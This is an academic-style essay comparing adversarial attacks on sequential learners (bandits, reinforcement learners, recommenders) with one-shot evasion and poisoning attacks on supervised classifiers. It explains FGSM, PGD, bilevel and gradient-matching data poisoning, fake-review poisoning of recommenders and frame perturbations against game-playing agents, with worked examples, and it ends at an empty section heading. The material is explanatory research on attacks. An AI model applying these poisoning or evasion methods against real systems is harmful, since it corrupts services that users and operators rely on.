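# Why attacks on sequential learners are harder than one-shot attacks on supervised models

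## Sequential learners, attackers and the terms of the comparison

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. The attacker alters data the system receives, often slightly, to make the system err in a way that suits the attacker. Researchers first studied attacks on supervised models such as image classifiers, which engineers train once on a fixed set of labelled examples and then deploy. They later studied attacks on sequential learners, such as recommenders, advertising systems, robots and game players, which act, observe what follows and adjust.

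Altering a single photograph to fool a classifier that has finished learning is about the simplest kind of attack. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists classifiers that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs among the well-known cases. The attacker looks for a small change to the picture, typically by following the model's gradient, and stops when the label changes. The attack leaves the classifier unchanged, and the next photograph is a separate problem.

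A restaurant recommender that updates with every click and rating is a sequential learner. An attacker cannot overwrite the ratings of thousands of real customers, as *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) points out, but can register fake accounts and submit false clicks and reviews. Each false item changes the recommender's estimate for some restaurant. The recommender uses these estimates to choose which restaurants to show, which affects where real customers go and which genuine ratings arrive next. By the time the attacker posts a tenth fake review, the first nine have changed both the recommender and the real data it receives.

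*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) argues that sequential learners are harder to attack than supervised models for three reasons: the attacker must act before future data exist, the samples depend on one another, and the attacker usually does not know how the environment works. The argument is plausible, but it does not distinguish between several kinds of learner or several senses of "harder".

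### Learners

Most theory of supervised learning assumes iid data: samples that come independently from one distribution that does not change, such as photographs picked at random from one archive. In supervised learning each sample is a pair $(x_i, y_i)$ of an input and its correct answer, for instance a photograph and the name of the sign in it. The learner picks, from some class $F$ of functions, the one with the smallest average loss on the training set:

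$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in F} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is. To a first approximation this is the only algorithm in statistical learning, according to Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, whereas no single exploration strategy is best for every problem in which the learner has to act. That matters to an attacker, who has to guess what the victim (the model or agent under attack) will do with the data.

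An online learner receives examples one at a time and must predict the answer to each before seeing the correct one. One such learner is a program that reads handwritten postcodes and learns the correct code after each envelope, whatever it predicted.

In each round, a bandit algorithm chooses one of $K$ options, called arms, and observes only that arm's reward. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes bandits from full-feedback online learning in this way. For example, a news site that shows one headline and records whether the reader clicks is running a bandit algorithm. It never finds out whether the reader would have clicked on another headline.

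Regret is what a learner loses by not knowing the best choice from the start. If arm $j$ has mean reward $\mu_j$ and the learner pulls arm $I_t$ in round $t$, its regret over $T$ rounds is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\max_j \mu_j - \mu_{I_t}\right).$$

If a site shows a headline with a 4 percent click rate 500 times when it could have shown one with a 10 percent rate, its regret is 30 clicks. A learner is called no-regret if its average regret per round tends to zero. Its total regret over $T$ rounds is then $o(T)$, meaning it grows more slowly than $T$, as $\sqrt{T}$ and $\log T$ do.

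In a bandit, every round starts from the same position. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds states. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. Reinforcement learning is learning to act in an MDP without knowing it beforehand. Suppose a video service can show a new user either a clip or the first episode of a series. The clip earns one click, and then the user leaves. The episode earns nothing but brings the user back the next day, when any recommendation earns two clicks before the user leaves.

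A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "show new users the episode". The value of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the reward that the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ per step. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it as an expected sum, which comes out term by term as

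$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\big|\; \text{start in } s\,\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that arrives $t$ steps later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy of showing the episode gives the new-user state a value of $0 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. The Q-function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same quantity with the first action fixed as well: here it is 1 for the clip and 1.8 for the episode, so the best policy passes up the immediate click.

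Q-learning estimates these numbers from experience. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the agent revises one entry of its table:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = 0.5$ and a table of zeros, one click on the clip raises that entry to 0.5. An attacker who adds $\delta$ to a reward therefore moves an entry by $\eta\delta$ at once, and the maximum on the right can carry part of the change to earlier states in later updates. The agent also has to try actions that look bad. The common rule, $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise the action with the highest entry, so that with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the service picks at random for one user in ten. Exploration has a theoretical purpose too: the proof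 that Q-learning finds the optimal Q-function, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) recounts it, needs the agent to visit every pair of state and action infinitely often.

Q-learning is off-policy, as *Learning to Play* (2026) defines the term, because it estimates the best policy regardless of which policy it follows. An on-policy learner improves its current policy using data from that policy. For example, it might play twenty games, update its policy, discard the games and play twenty more. A corrupted game then directly affects one update, and afterwards has influence only through the policy it helped to form.

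### What the attacker changes, knows and pays

An evasion attack, such as the altered stop sign, changes the inputs of a trained model or policy but not its parameters. A poisoning attack changes the data or rewards from which the victim learns. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a spam filter that keeps adapting its threshold and an attacker who sends it specially designed emails until certain spam gets through. NIST separates the two attacks by stage, with poisoning in training and evasion in deployment. But this kind of filter learns while deployed, so the better test is whether the victim learns from the altered item.

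In NIST's usage, a white-box attacker knows the whole machine-learning system, including its training data and architecture, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most send it queries. These terms are ambiguous for sequential learners because an attacker can know about the learner, the environment or both, and a result for "white-box attackers" means little unless the reader knows which. *The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) separates information about the agent (its algorithm, parameters and reward function) from information about the environment. Sun and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker that knows the learner's algorithm and policy but not the MDP. The usage is nearly the reverse in *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026), where the white-box attacker computes the attack from the MDP's parameters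 and needs to know about the learner only that it is no-regret.

An attack budget limits what the attacker may do, and an attack cost is a quantity the attacker tries to keep small. Sun and colleagues limit both the number of training iterations the attacker may poison and the size of the change within each one. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, let the attacker turn each true reward $r_t^0$ into $r_t^0 - \alpha_t$ and define the cost as $\sum_t |\alpha_t|$. Zeng and colleagues count fake samples, and also add up how far each fake reward lies from the true mean of its arm. These measures can give very different totals. Erasing thirty real clicks has a cost of 30 by the measure of Jun and colleagues. Adding thirty fake non-clicks to a headline with a 10 percent click rate counts as thirty samples, but the total deviation is only $30 \times 0.1 =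 3$.

In an MDP, where the changes fall also matters. MPI-SWS's tutorial *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022) contrasts two ways to measure an attack's size. One weights every state-action pair equally, and the other weights each pair by how often the victim visits it after the attack has succeeded. Under the second measure, a change of 0.1 to a reward that the victim collects 10,000 times adds up to 1,000, while a change of 5 to a reward that it collects twenty times adds up to 100.

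### Three ways in which independence fails

An action in an MDP affects later states as well as the immediate reward, even when the victim has stopped learning. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) explains that one tiny change to an observation at the right moment can push a policy into situations unlike its training data, where its errors compound. Behavioural cloning is supervised learning on recorded demonstrations, so later states depend on earlier actions whatever the training method. This dependence can also make an attack backfire. Sun and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to lower an agent's total reward but looks only one step ahead, and so steers the agent to the less rewarding action, which leads to a state with a much higher reward. The same can happen with the video service, where pushing it from the clip (one click) to the episode (none)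 raises its discounted total from 1 to 1.8.

Even when the stream is iid, dependence can enter through learning, since each update changes the model that processes the next item. Suppose an estimate $w$ follows $w \leftarrow (1-\eta)w + \eta z$ for each new item $z$. If the attacker adds $\delta$ to one item and $k$ genuine items follow, a shift of $\eta\delta(1-\eta)^k$ remains. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1$, corrupting the last item leaves a shift of 0.1, while corrupting the item twenty places earlier leaves about 0.012, so the attacker also has to consider timing. Zhu and colleagues distinguish batch from sequential learners on this basis, because the order of the items does not affect a batch learner, whereas anyone who supplies data to a sequential learner has to choose the order too.

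The data stop being iid when the policy decides which data the learner collects. Foster and Rakhlin call this interactivity and illustrate it with a doctor who observes the effects only of the treatments given. Interactivity can help an attacker. After enough fake one-star reviews, the recommender stops showing a restaurant, and the customers who would have corrected its rating never come. Zeng and colleagues base their attack on this effect. Once an arm's estimate has fallen far enough below the target's, the bandit's exploration rule keeps it from choosing that arm often. The postcode reader, by contrast, would go on receiving genuine envelopes, and the false ones would count for less and less. Behzadan and Munir note a related problem for the defender. Defences for supervised models look for a shift in the distribution of the training data, but in reinforcement learning exploration shifts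 the distribution even without an attack.

| Case | Actions change later states | Updates change the model | Policy decides which data arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier (road signs) | no | no | no |
| Batch-trained model (one stored archive) | no | only within one training run | no |
| Online learner on an iid stream (postcodes) | no | yes | no |
| Bandit (headlines) | no | yes | yes |
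| Reinforcement learner (video service) | yes | yes | yes |

A batch-trained network does update step by step, but whoever poisons it settles on the data before the run begins.

Some systems don't fit neatly into either category. When a reinforcement learner has finished training and only acts, the only remaining dependence is through states. One that learns from a stored log of someone else's actions gives the attacker the whole dataset in advance, much as a supervised model does. Chi and colleagues also consider learners with a simulator that returns an independent sample for any state and action they query, so the label "reinforcement learning" is not enough to classify a system. Behzadan and Munir write that experience replay, in which the agent stores its past steps and trains on random batches of them, restores the iid setting. That seems too strong, because the agent's own policies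 still determined what was stored, even though shuffling breaks the link between neighbouring samples.

### Four meanings of "harder"

An attack can be harder because it takes more computation to find, requires the attacker to know more, needs more corruption, or is less likely to succeed. An attack that is harder in one of these ways is often no harder in another.

An attack is easier to compute when the attacker knows the MDP. For an attacker who knows all of it and may change its rewards freely, the MPI-SWS tutorial reduces finding the smallest change that makes a target policy (the policy the attacker wants the victim to learn) optimal to a convex program, which standard software solves efficiently. An attacker who doesn't know the MDP cannot write that program. Sun and colleagues, who assume no knowledge of the MDP, call their full formulation prohibitive to solve directly, partly because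 the future observations are missing and partly because choosing which few iterations to poison resembles a class of problems that are generally NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all of them quickly.

However, an attacker with limited knowledge may need little corruption, even against a learner that chooses its own data. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, attack bandit algorithms designed for rewards that follow no fixed distribution. Their attacker knows only the rate at which the victim's regret grows, but can make the victim choose a target arm in all but $o(T)$ rounds with $o(T)$ total corruption. The attack by Jun and colleagues does not require knowing the arms' mean rewards, and its total corruption grows only as $\log T$.

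Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give the opposite case. They study MDPs whose rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features, and show that solving a convex program determines whether an attacker can impose a given target policy at an attack cost of $o(T)$ over $T$ episodes. In some environments this is impossible, and the cost must grow in proportion to $T$ even if the learner is a standard one with no defences and the attacker knows everything and can solve the program quickly. Other environments in the same class can be attacked at $o(T)$ cost, so the sequential setting cannot explain the difference.

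The chance of success depends on how long the attacker can wait. A fixed change of rewards eventually works on any reasonable learner, but according to the MPI-SWS tutorial, the wait can grow exponentially with the number of states. An attack that responds to the victim's Q-table at every step can reduce this to polynomial growth for some target policies, but the attacker must know that table.

The comparison depends even more on what counts as success. An attack on the stop-sign classifier needs only one wrong label. Jun and colleagues require the victim to pull the target arm in all but $o(T)$ rounds, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues require the target policy to be optimal in every state that the learner can reach. Some of the apparent difficulty of attacking sequential learners comes from these more demanding goals. An attacker who wants only one bad recommendation to one user faces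 a problem much closer to fooling the stop-sign classifier.

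## One-shot attacks on supervised models

To fool a trained classifier, an attacker looks for the picture with the highest loss among all those that differ from the original by no more than a permitted amount. This is a single optimization problem in which the original picture, its correct label and the classifier's parameters stay fixed. Poisoning a stored training set is also a single optimization problem, but a harder one, because the changed data affect the loss only through a training run.

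### One gradient step

Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$ with correct label $y$. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) allows the attacker to change each entry of $x$ by at most $\epsilon$. The paper uses this kind of limit because an 8-bit image discards any brightness difference below 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes that small.

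For a small change $\eta$, the loss is roughly linear:

$$J(\theta, x+\eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \eta_i g_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y).$$

The attacker controls only the sum, and its terms do not interact. Each one is largest when $\eta_i$ equals $\epsilon$ for a positive $g_i$ and $-\epsilon$ for a negative one. Together these choices give the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

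$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives every $g_i$ in a single pass, so the attack takes about as much computation as one training step on one example. The attacker must know the model's parameters, which makes this a white-box attack with respect to the model.

Many tiny changes can add up to a large one, as a linear model shows. Suppose a model has 1,000 inputs and gives the score $w^\top x$, with weights of average absolute size 0.1. Moving every input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by

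$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 1.$$

If a positive score means "stop sign", the same change made in the opposite direction lowers a picture's score from 0.6 to −0.4, which changes the label. Changes with random signs would mostly cancel out. If all the weights had size 0.1, the typical shift would be only about 0.03. The worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so large images are more vulnerable than small ones.

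For logistic regression, FGSM finds the most damaging permitted change exactly, because the loss depends on the input only through a linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon = 0.25$, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. Changing pixels by a quarter of their range is visible, but people can still read the digits.

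FGSM is an approximation on neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it works anyway because networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation on networks that are linear within each of many small regions of the input space. The path from an image to its FGSM version crossed many of these regions, and tended to cross them more densely than a path in a random direction, so FGSM's success does not show that the network is linear over the whole step. The gradient at the original image may be a poor guide for an attacker by the end of the step.

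### Repeated steps on the same input

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and computing the gradient again after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of permitted changes, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. Projected gradient descent increases the loss by descending the negative loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a limit of 8 brightness levels and steps of 2 on small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. A pixel that starts at 100 can reach 108 in four steps. A fifth step in the same direction would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient changes sign,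 the pixel can move back down.

The attacker computes all the steps on a copy of the model, and the victim model receives only the final image, so the attack is one-shot despite the superscript $t$. A bad step wastes only some computing time, since the attacker can discard it and start again from another point. In a sequential attack, by contrast, someone posting fake restaurant reviews cannot undo the third review's influence after seeing what happened by the ninth.

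The extra steps make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues attacked a network they had trained to resist adversarial changes, which classified 87.3 percent of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1 percent under FGSM, 50.0 percent under seven steps of PGD and 45.8 percent under twenty.

The loss has many local maxima, so PGD could stop far below the worst case. To see how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The experiment covered only particular networks and datasets, and it does not rule out rare, much higher maxima.

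Attacks also work better when the attacker knows the victim's parameters. Seven steps using gradients from an independently trained copy of the same network left the victim's accuracy at 64.2 percent, compared with 50.0 percent using the victim's own gradients. Attackers can also apply FGSM to the frames a trained game-playing agent sees, but in that setting a wrong action also changes the frames that follow.

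### A training run inside the attack

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, write the poisoning of a dataset as a bilevel problem, an optimization that has another optimization as its constraint:

$$\min_{D}\; R_A(\hat\theta_D) + E_A(D, D_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta_D \in \arg\min_\theta O_L(D, \theta).$$

$D_0$ is the clean dataset and $D$ is the poisoned one. The victim minimizes $O_L$ in training. $R_A$ measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, and $E_A$ measures the attacker's effort, for example the total size of the changes.

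Trial and error is slow because the attacker must solve the inner problem, retraining the model, to test each change. If the attacker can adjust 100 numbers and training takes a minute, testing a small change to each number takes 100 minutes and gives the direction for only one step. The attacker therefore needs a formula for how the trained parameters change with the data.

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) presents an attack on the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. The attacker adds one training point with a fixed false label and adjusts its features to raise the classifier's loss on a separate validation set. The attacker retrains the classifier, computes the gradient of this loss, moves the point a short distance, and repeats until the loss stops rising.

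"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" tested its attack on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images at a time. In the runs it illustrates, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent. The attack flipped the label of an ordinary image and then optimized the image itself, which did much more damage than flipping the label alone. For example, when a 7 was labeled "1", the attack straightened the lower part of its stroke, making it look more like a 1. But one image in 100 is a large share of a dataset, and results varied widely between runs, so these figures are weak evidence of what one bad image would do among a million.

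### Replacing the training run with an equation

The formula comes from the conditions that hold when training has finished. If the victim's objective is smooth and strictly convex and has no constraints, at most one parameter vector makes its gradient zero, and that vector is the minimum. The attacker can therefore replace "$\theta$ is the result of training on $D$" with the equation

$$\nabla_\theta O_L(D, \theta) = 0.$$

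For a learner with constraints, such as the support vector machine, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions play the same role. They combine the zero-gradient equation with terms for the constraints.

Now let the attacker change one number $z$ in the data, such as a pixel or a numerical label, by a small amount $dz$. The parameters move by some $d\theta$, and after retraining the gradient must again be zero. The two effects on it therefore cancel:

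$$\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} O_L\, d\theta + \nabla^2_{\theta z} O_L\, dz = 0,$$

and so

$$\frac{d\theta}{dz} = -\big[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} O_L\big]^{-1}\, \nabla^2_{\theta z} O_L.$$

This is the implicit derivative of the trained parameters with respect to a training point. The term $\nabla^2_{\theta z} O_L$ measures how much a change in $z$ changes the gradient of $O_L$ with respect to $\theta$. The inverse matrix converts that change into a shift in the parameters, which is smaller when the other data and any penalty constrain them more tightly. Multiplying by the gradient of $R_A$ with respect to $\theta$ gives the derivative of the attacker's objective with respect to $z$. The attacker then needs one training run per step, however many numbers there are to adjust.

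Ridge regression makes a small example. The learner fits a line through the origin, $y = \theta x$, by minimizing

$$\tfrac12\sum_i (y_i - \theta x_i)^2 + \tfrac12\lambda\theta^2,$$

where the penalty $\lambda$ pulls the slope towards zero. With the points $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ and $\lambda = 1$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \lambda} = \frac{1 + 4}{1 + 4 + 1} = \frac56.$$

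Suppose the attacker wants a slope of zero and may change only the labels. The second derivative in $\theta$ is 6, so the implicit derivative with respect to label $y_j$ is $x_j/6$, which comes to $1/6$ for the first point and $1/3$ for the second. Because the slope is linear in the labels, the formula holds for changes of any size. The changes $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ must satisfy

$$\tfrac16\delta_1 + \tfrac13\delta_2 = -\tfrac56, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta_1 + 2\delta_2 = -5.$$

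The shortest vector that does so is $(-1,-2)$, with length $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$. It turns both labels into 0, so the fitted line is flat.

"Shortest" here means smallest in Euclidean length. If we instead measure an attack's size by the sum of the absolute changes, $(-1,-2)$ has size 3, and leaving the first label alone and lowering the second by 2.5 is a smaller attack.

Mei and Zhu found the same dependence on the cost measure in real data, the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. Ordinary least squares gives a slope of about −0.1 days per year, a warming trend that their fictitious attacker wanted to hide. When the cost was the sum of squared changes, the best attack tilted the whole series. If the slope is exactly −0.1, this moves the first and last years by 5 days each and the years between by less. When the cost was the sum of absolute changes,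 the best attack altered only the last year, which works out to a change of about 172 days. Both attacks flatten the fitted line, but anyone who looked at the second dataset would notice something wrong with the final winter.

Labels are the easy case. Suppose the attacker of the ridge learner must leave the labels alone and can only move the second point's input, $x_2$, away from 2. The slope becomes

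$$\hat\theta(x_2) = \frac{1 + 2x_2}{2 + x_2^2}.$$

At $x_2 = 2$ the implicit derivative is $-2/9$, so an attacker who follows the gradient towards a slope of zero increases $x_2$. The slope falls to 0.21 at $x_2 = 10$ but never reaches zero. Decreasing $x_2$ to −0.5 makes the slope exactly zero, but the slope first rises to 1. The attacker's problem isn't convex in the data, even though the victim's problem is convex in $\theta$ for any fixed data. Biggio and colleagues faced the same difficulty, and their method finds a good local maximum but doesn't guarantee that it is the best one.

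The attacker also has to know how the learner works. Zhu and colleagues point out that ridge regression shrinks its estimates, so an attacker who wants a particular slope must exaggerate the labels by an amount that depends on the penalty $\lambda$. In the example above, a slope of 1 requires $\sum_i x_i y_i$ to equal 6 if $\lambda$ is 1 and 7 if $\lambda$ is 2. A slope of zero is an exception, since labels that make the sum zero work for every penalty.

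### Fixed datasets can still be hard to attack

Mei and Zhu note that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general. An attacker can use the implicit derivative to find a local solution instead, but only if they can change the data by small amounts.

In *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (2015), Mei and Zhu study an attacker who flips yes-or-no labels to pull a classifier towards a target model. Flipping label $i$ improves the target model's fit to the data by $g_i$ and uses $c_i$ of the attack budget. The attacker chooses which labels to flip to get the largest total gain within the budget. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. A greedy rule, which keeps taking the flip that still fits the budget and has the most gain per unit, can miss the best set of flips. Suppose the budget is 10 and three flips have gains of 7, 5 and 5 and use 6, 5 and 5 units. The greedy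 rule takes the first flip, has 4 units left and must stop with a gain of 7, whereas the other two flips together gain 10.

Mei and Zhu cite a guarantee that a greedy algorithm reaches at least $1 - 1/\sqrt{e}$, about 39 percent, of the best total gain. Even the best total does not guarantee that the victim learns the target model, because the gains measure only how well that model fits the poisoned labels and the calculation leaves out the actual training run.

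Proving that an attack is the worst possible is also hard when the data are continuous. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) study an attacker who adds a fixed number of points with prescribed labels and chooses their features to maximize the victim's loss on the clean training data. A penalty makes the victim's objective strongly convex, so the trained model is the only one with zero gradient, and the zero-gradient equation can replace the training step exactly. That equation still contains the S-shaped logistic function and products of unknowns, which ordinary convex solvers cannot handle.

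The logistic function can be removed by replacing each of its values with a separate variable and adding a single convex inequality that can hold only if every variable has the right value. This leaves only the products. A global solver can then divide the possible values into smaller and smaller ranges and calculate a limit on the damage any attack could do in each range.

On eight datasets, this version gave substantially tighter limits than the direct one in the same time, but proving an attack optimal remained difficult. Moreira Costa and colleagues report that Guedes-Ayala and colleagues, who attacked ridge regression in 2025, could find provably optimal attacks only in toy cases. Local searches found attacks that worsened the victim's predictions on most of the eight datasets. Most attackers need only a harmful dataset, and finding one is evidently much easier than proving that no worse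 one exists.

### What changes for neural networks

The implicit derivative assumes that training has a single solution that changes smoothly with the data, but a neural network's training objective has many solutions. For example, a network with two weights that predicts $y = abx$ fits data on the line $y = x$ perfectly whenever $ab = 1$, such as when $a = b = 1$ or when $a = 2$ and $b = 1/2$. The loss is constant along the curve $ab = 1$, so its matrix of second derivatives has no inverse there and the formula cannot be used.

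All the solutions in this small example make the same predictions, but large networks also have solutions that agree on the training data and differ on other inputs. The solution a victim reaches depends on the random starting weights and the order of the examples, and the zero-gradient equation doesn't identify it. The equation may not hold, because engineers often stop training before the gradient reaches zero. Inverting the matrix directly would also be impractical with millions of weights.

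*Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) observes that heuristic attacks have become appealing because the bilevel problem takes so much computation to solve. Attackers can also approximate the derivative in several ways.

One is to unroll training. The attacker treats the victim as a known sequence of updates,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta O_L(D, \theta_t),$$

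where $\eta$ is now the learning rate, and differentiates through each of them. For the ridge learner, with a starting slope of 0 and $\eta = 0.1$, the slope after one, two and three updates is 0.5, 0.7 and 0.78, on its way to 5/6. Its derivative with respect to the second label is 0.2, 0.28 and 0.312, on its way to 1/3.

The attacker gets a usable answer without assuming that training has converged or has only one solution. But the answer is specific to one starting point and one order of updates, and the computation grows with the number of updates. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) was an early attempt to apply this kind of gradient-based poisoning to deep networks. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) applied a low-compute approximation of the curvature matrix to poisoning image classifiers, with a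 second network that turned random noise into the poisoned samples.

Gradient matching avoids the inner problem almost entirely. Suppose the attacker wants the trained network to give a particular test image $x_t$ the false label $y_p$. The direct way to teach this would be to train on the pair $(x_t, y_p)$, which would push the weights $w$ along the gradient $g_t = \nabla_w \ell(x_t, y_p; w)$. The attacker instead makes faint changes to some ordinary training images, leaving their labels correct, so that their combined gradient $G$ points in nearly the same direction as $g_t$. A training step of size $\eta$ on those images changes the loss on the false label by about

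$$-\eta\, G^\top g_t,$$

which is negative whenever the two gradients point roughly the same way. As the victim fits the altered images, it also learns the mistake. The attacker can do the matching on a network that has already finished training on clean data, and hope that the gradients stay similar during the victim's own run.

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the gradient matching attack on CIFAR-10, with 1 percent of the training set poisoned. The attacker knew the clean data, the network's architecture and the training procedure, but not the random starting weights. They attacked 100 test images of planes, tried each of the nine false labels, and trained eight networks from scratch for each combination of image and label. On average the attack succeeded 78.94 percent of the time. The same poisoned images misled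 networks that began from different weights, so the existence of many possible solutions does not protect the victim.

Success rates varied widely around the average. About 59 percent of the combinations succeeded in all eight runs, while about 17 percent succeeded in fewer than 40 percent of runs. Xu and colleagues then measured how consistently networks classified each image correctly during clean training. The attack succeeded 47.28 percent of the time on the 50 planes that networks classified most reliably, and 93.83 percent of the time on the 50 they classified least reliably. Some of this gap may come from images that the clean network already misclassified. The measure also failed to predict difficulty consistently on the TinyImageNet dataset, which has 200 classes, perhaps because there are few examples of each. Even so, an attacker who needs one specific, clear image misclassified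 has a much lower chance of success than the average.

### The assumptions behind these attacks

All of these methods assume that the input or dataset stays fixed while the attacker works on it. FGSM and PGD compute gradients at a fixed image, and bilevel poisoning starts from a known $D_0$. Biggio and colleagues suggest that an attacker without the victim's exact data can sometimes use a substitute from the same distribution. The assumption also holds for a reinforcement learner trained on a stored batch of rewards and for a language model trained on a finished file of human preferences.

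The attacker also makes a single decision. It may involve thousands of pixel changes or 500 altered images, and the attacker may revise it many times in private, but it takes effect all at once. The victim does nothing in the meantime that would give the attacker a reason to change it.

An attacker must know the loss to compute the gradients. Evasion requires the loss as a function of the input, and poisoning also requires the victim's training objective, including details such as the ridge penalty. Substitute models relax this requirement but weaken the attack. PGD lost part of its effect when the gradients came from a copy, and Xu and colleagues note that the performance of targeted poisoning drops severely under similar conditions.

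Finally, as with the altered stop sign, the attack does not affect later data. A false label in an archive changes the model the victim trains on it, but not the other images in the archive.

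## Attacks on a trained policy, where each action changes later states

A trained game-playing agent maps images to actions much as a classifier maps images to labels, so an attacker can use FGSM or PGD on the frames the agent sees. But each action also affects which frames come next, and therefore what the attacker can do later.

### One frame at a time

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied FGSM to every frame of four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. FGSM needs a correct answer to move away from, and nobody labels the frames of a video game with the correct move. Huang and colleagues assumed that the agent plays well and used its own favourite action instead. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ on seeing frame $s$, and $a^*$ is its most probable action, the attacker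 changes the frame to increase

$$J(s) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid s).$$

One of the three training algorithms tested, the deep Q-network (DQN), is a neural version of Q-learning that outputs Q-values rather than probabilities. To attack a DQN agent, the attacker first converts the Q-values into probabilities, making each action's probability proportional to $e^{Q}$.

Changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, often halved the agent's return (its total reward over an episode, such as one game). Rounding the image to 8 bits would erase a change this small, so the attacker would have to alter the network's input directly rather than the picture on the screen. When the limit applied to the total change instead of the change per pixel, the best perturbation of one Pong frame added a fake ball below the real one.

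These white-box attacks used the agent's own gradients. Attacks using gradients from a different agent trained on the same game did less damage, and less still if that agent had been trained with a different algorithm, but they lowered the return significantly in most games.

The attacker computes one gradient per frame, so the attack takes about as much computation as fooling a classifier once per frame. But the loss $J$ does not include the reward or any later frames.

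### A wrong action can raise the return

As with the video service, an attacker who minimizes the immediate reward can help the victim. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, while action B gives 0 and then 10 on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 1 for A and $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ for B, so an attacker who pushes the agent from A to B lowers its immediate reward but raises its return from 1 to 9.

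The FGSM attack fails in the same way against this agent, because it only makes the agent's favourite action less likely. It works against a well-trained agent, which prefers B, because that agent then takes A and loses 8. Huang and colleagues' assumption that the agent plays well therefore matters a great deal.

A wrong action may barely reduce an agent's return. In Pong, the paddle's movement hardly matters while the ball is on the far side of the screen. An attack that discourages the best action may also just lead the agent to take the second best. An attacker who wants a low return therefore has to know which mistakes would lower it substantially. Attacks on image classifiers don't have this problem if any wrong label will do.

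### Choosing the moment and the destination

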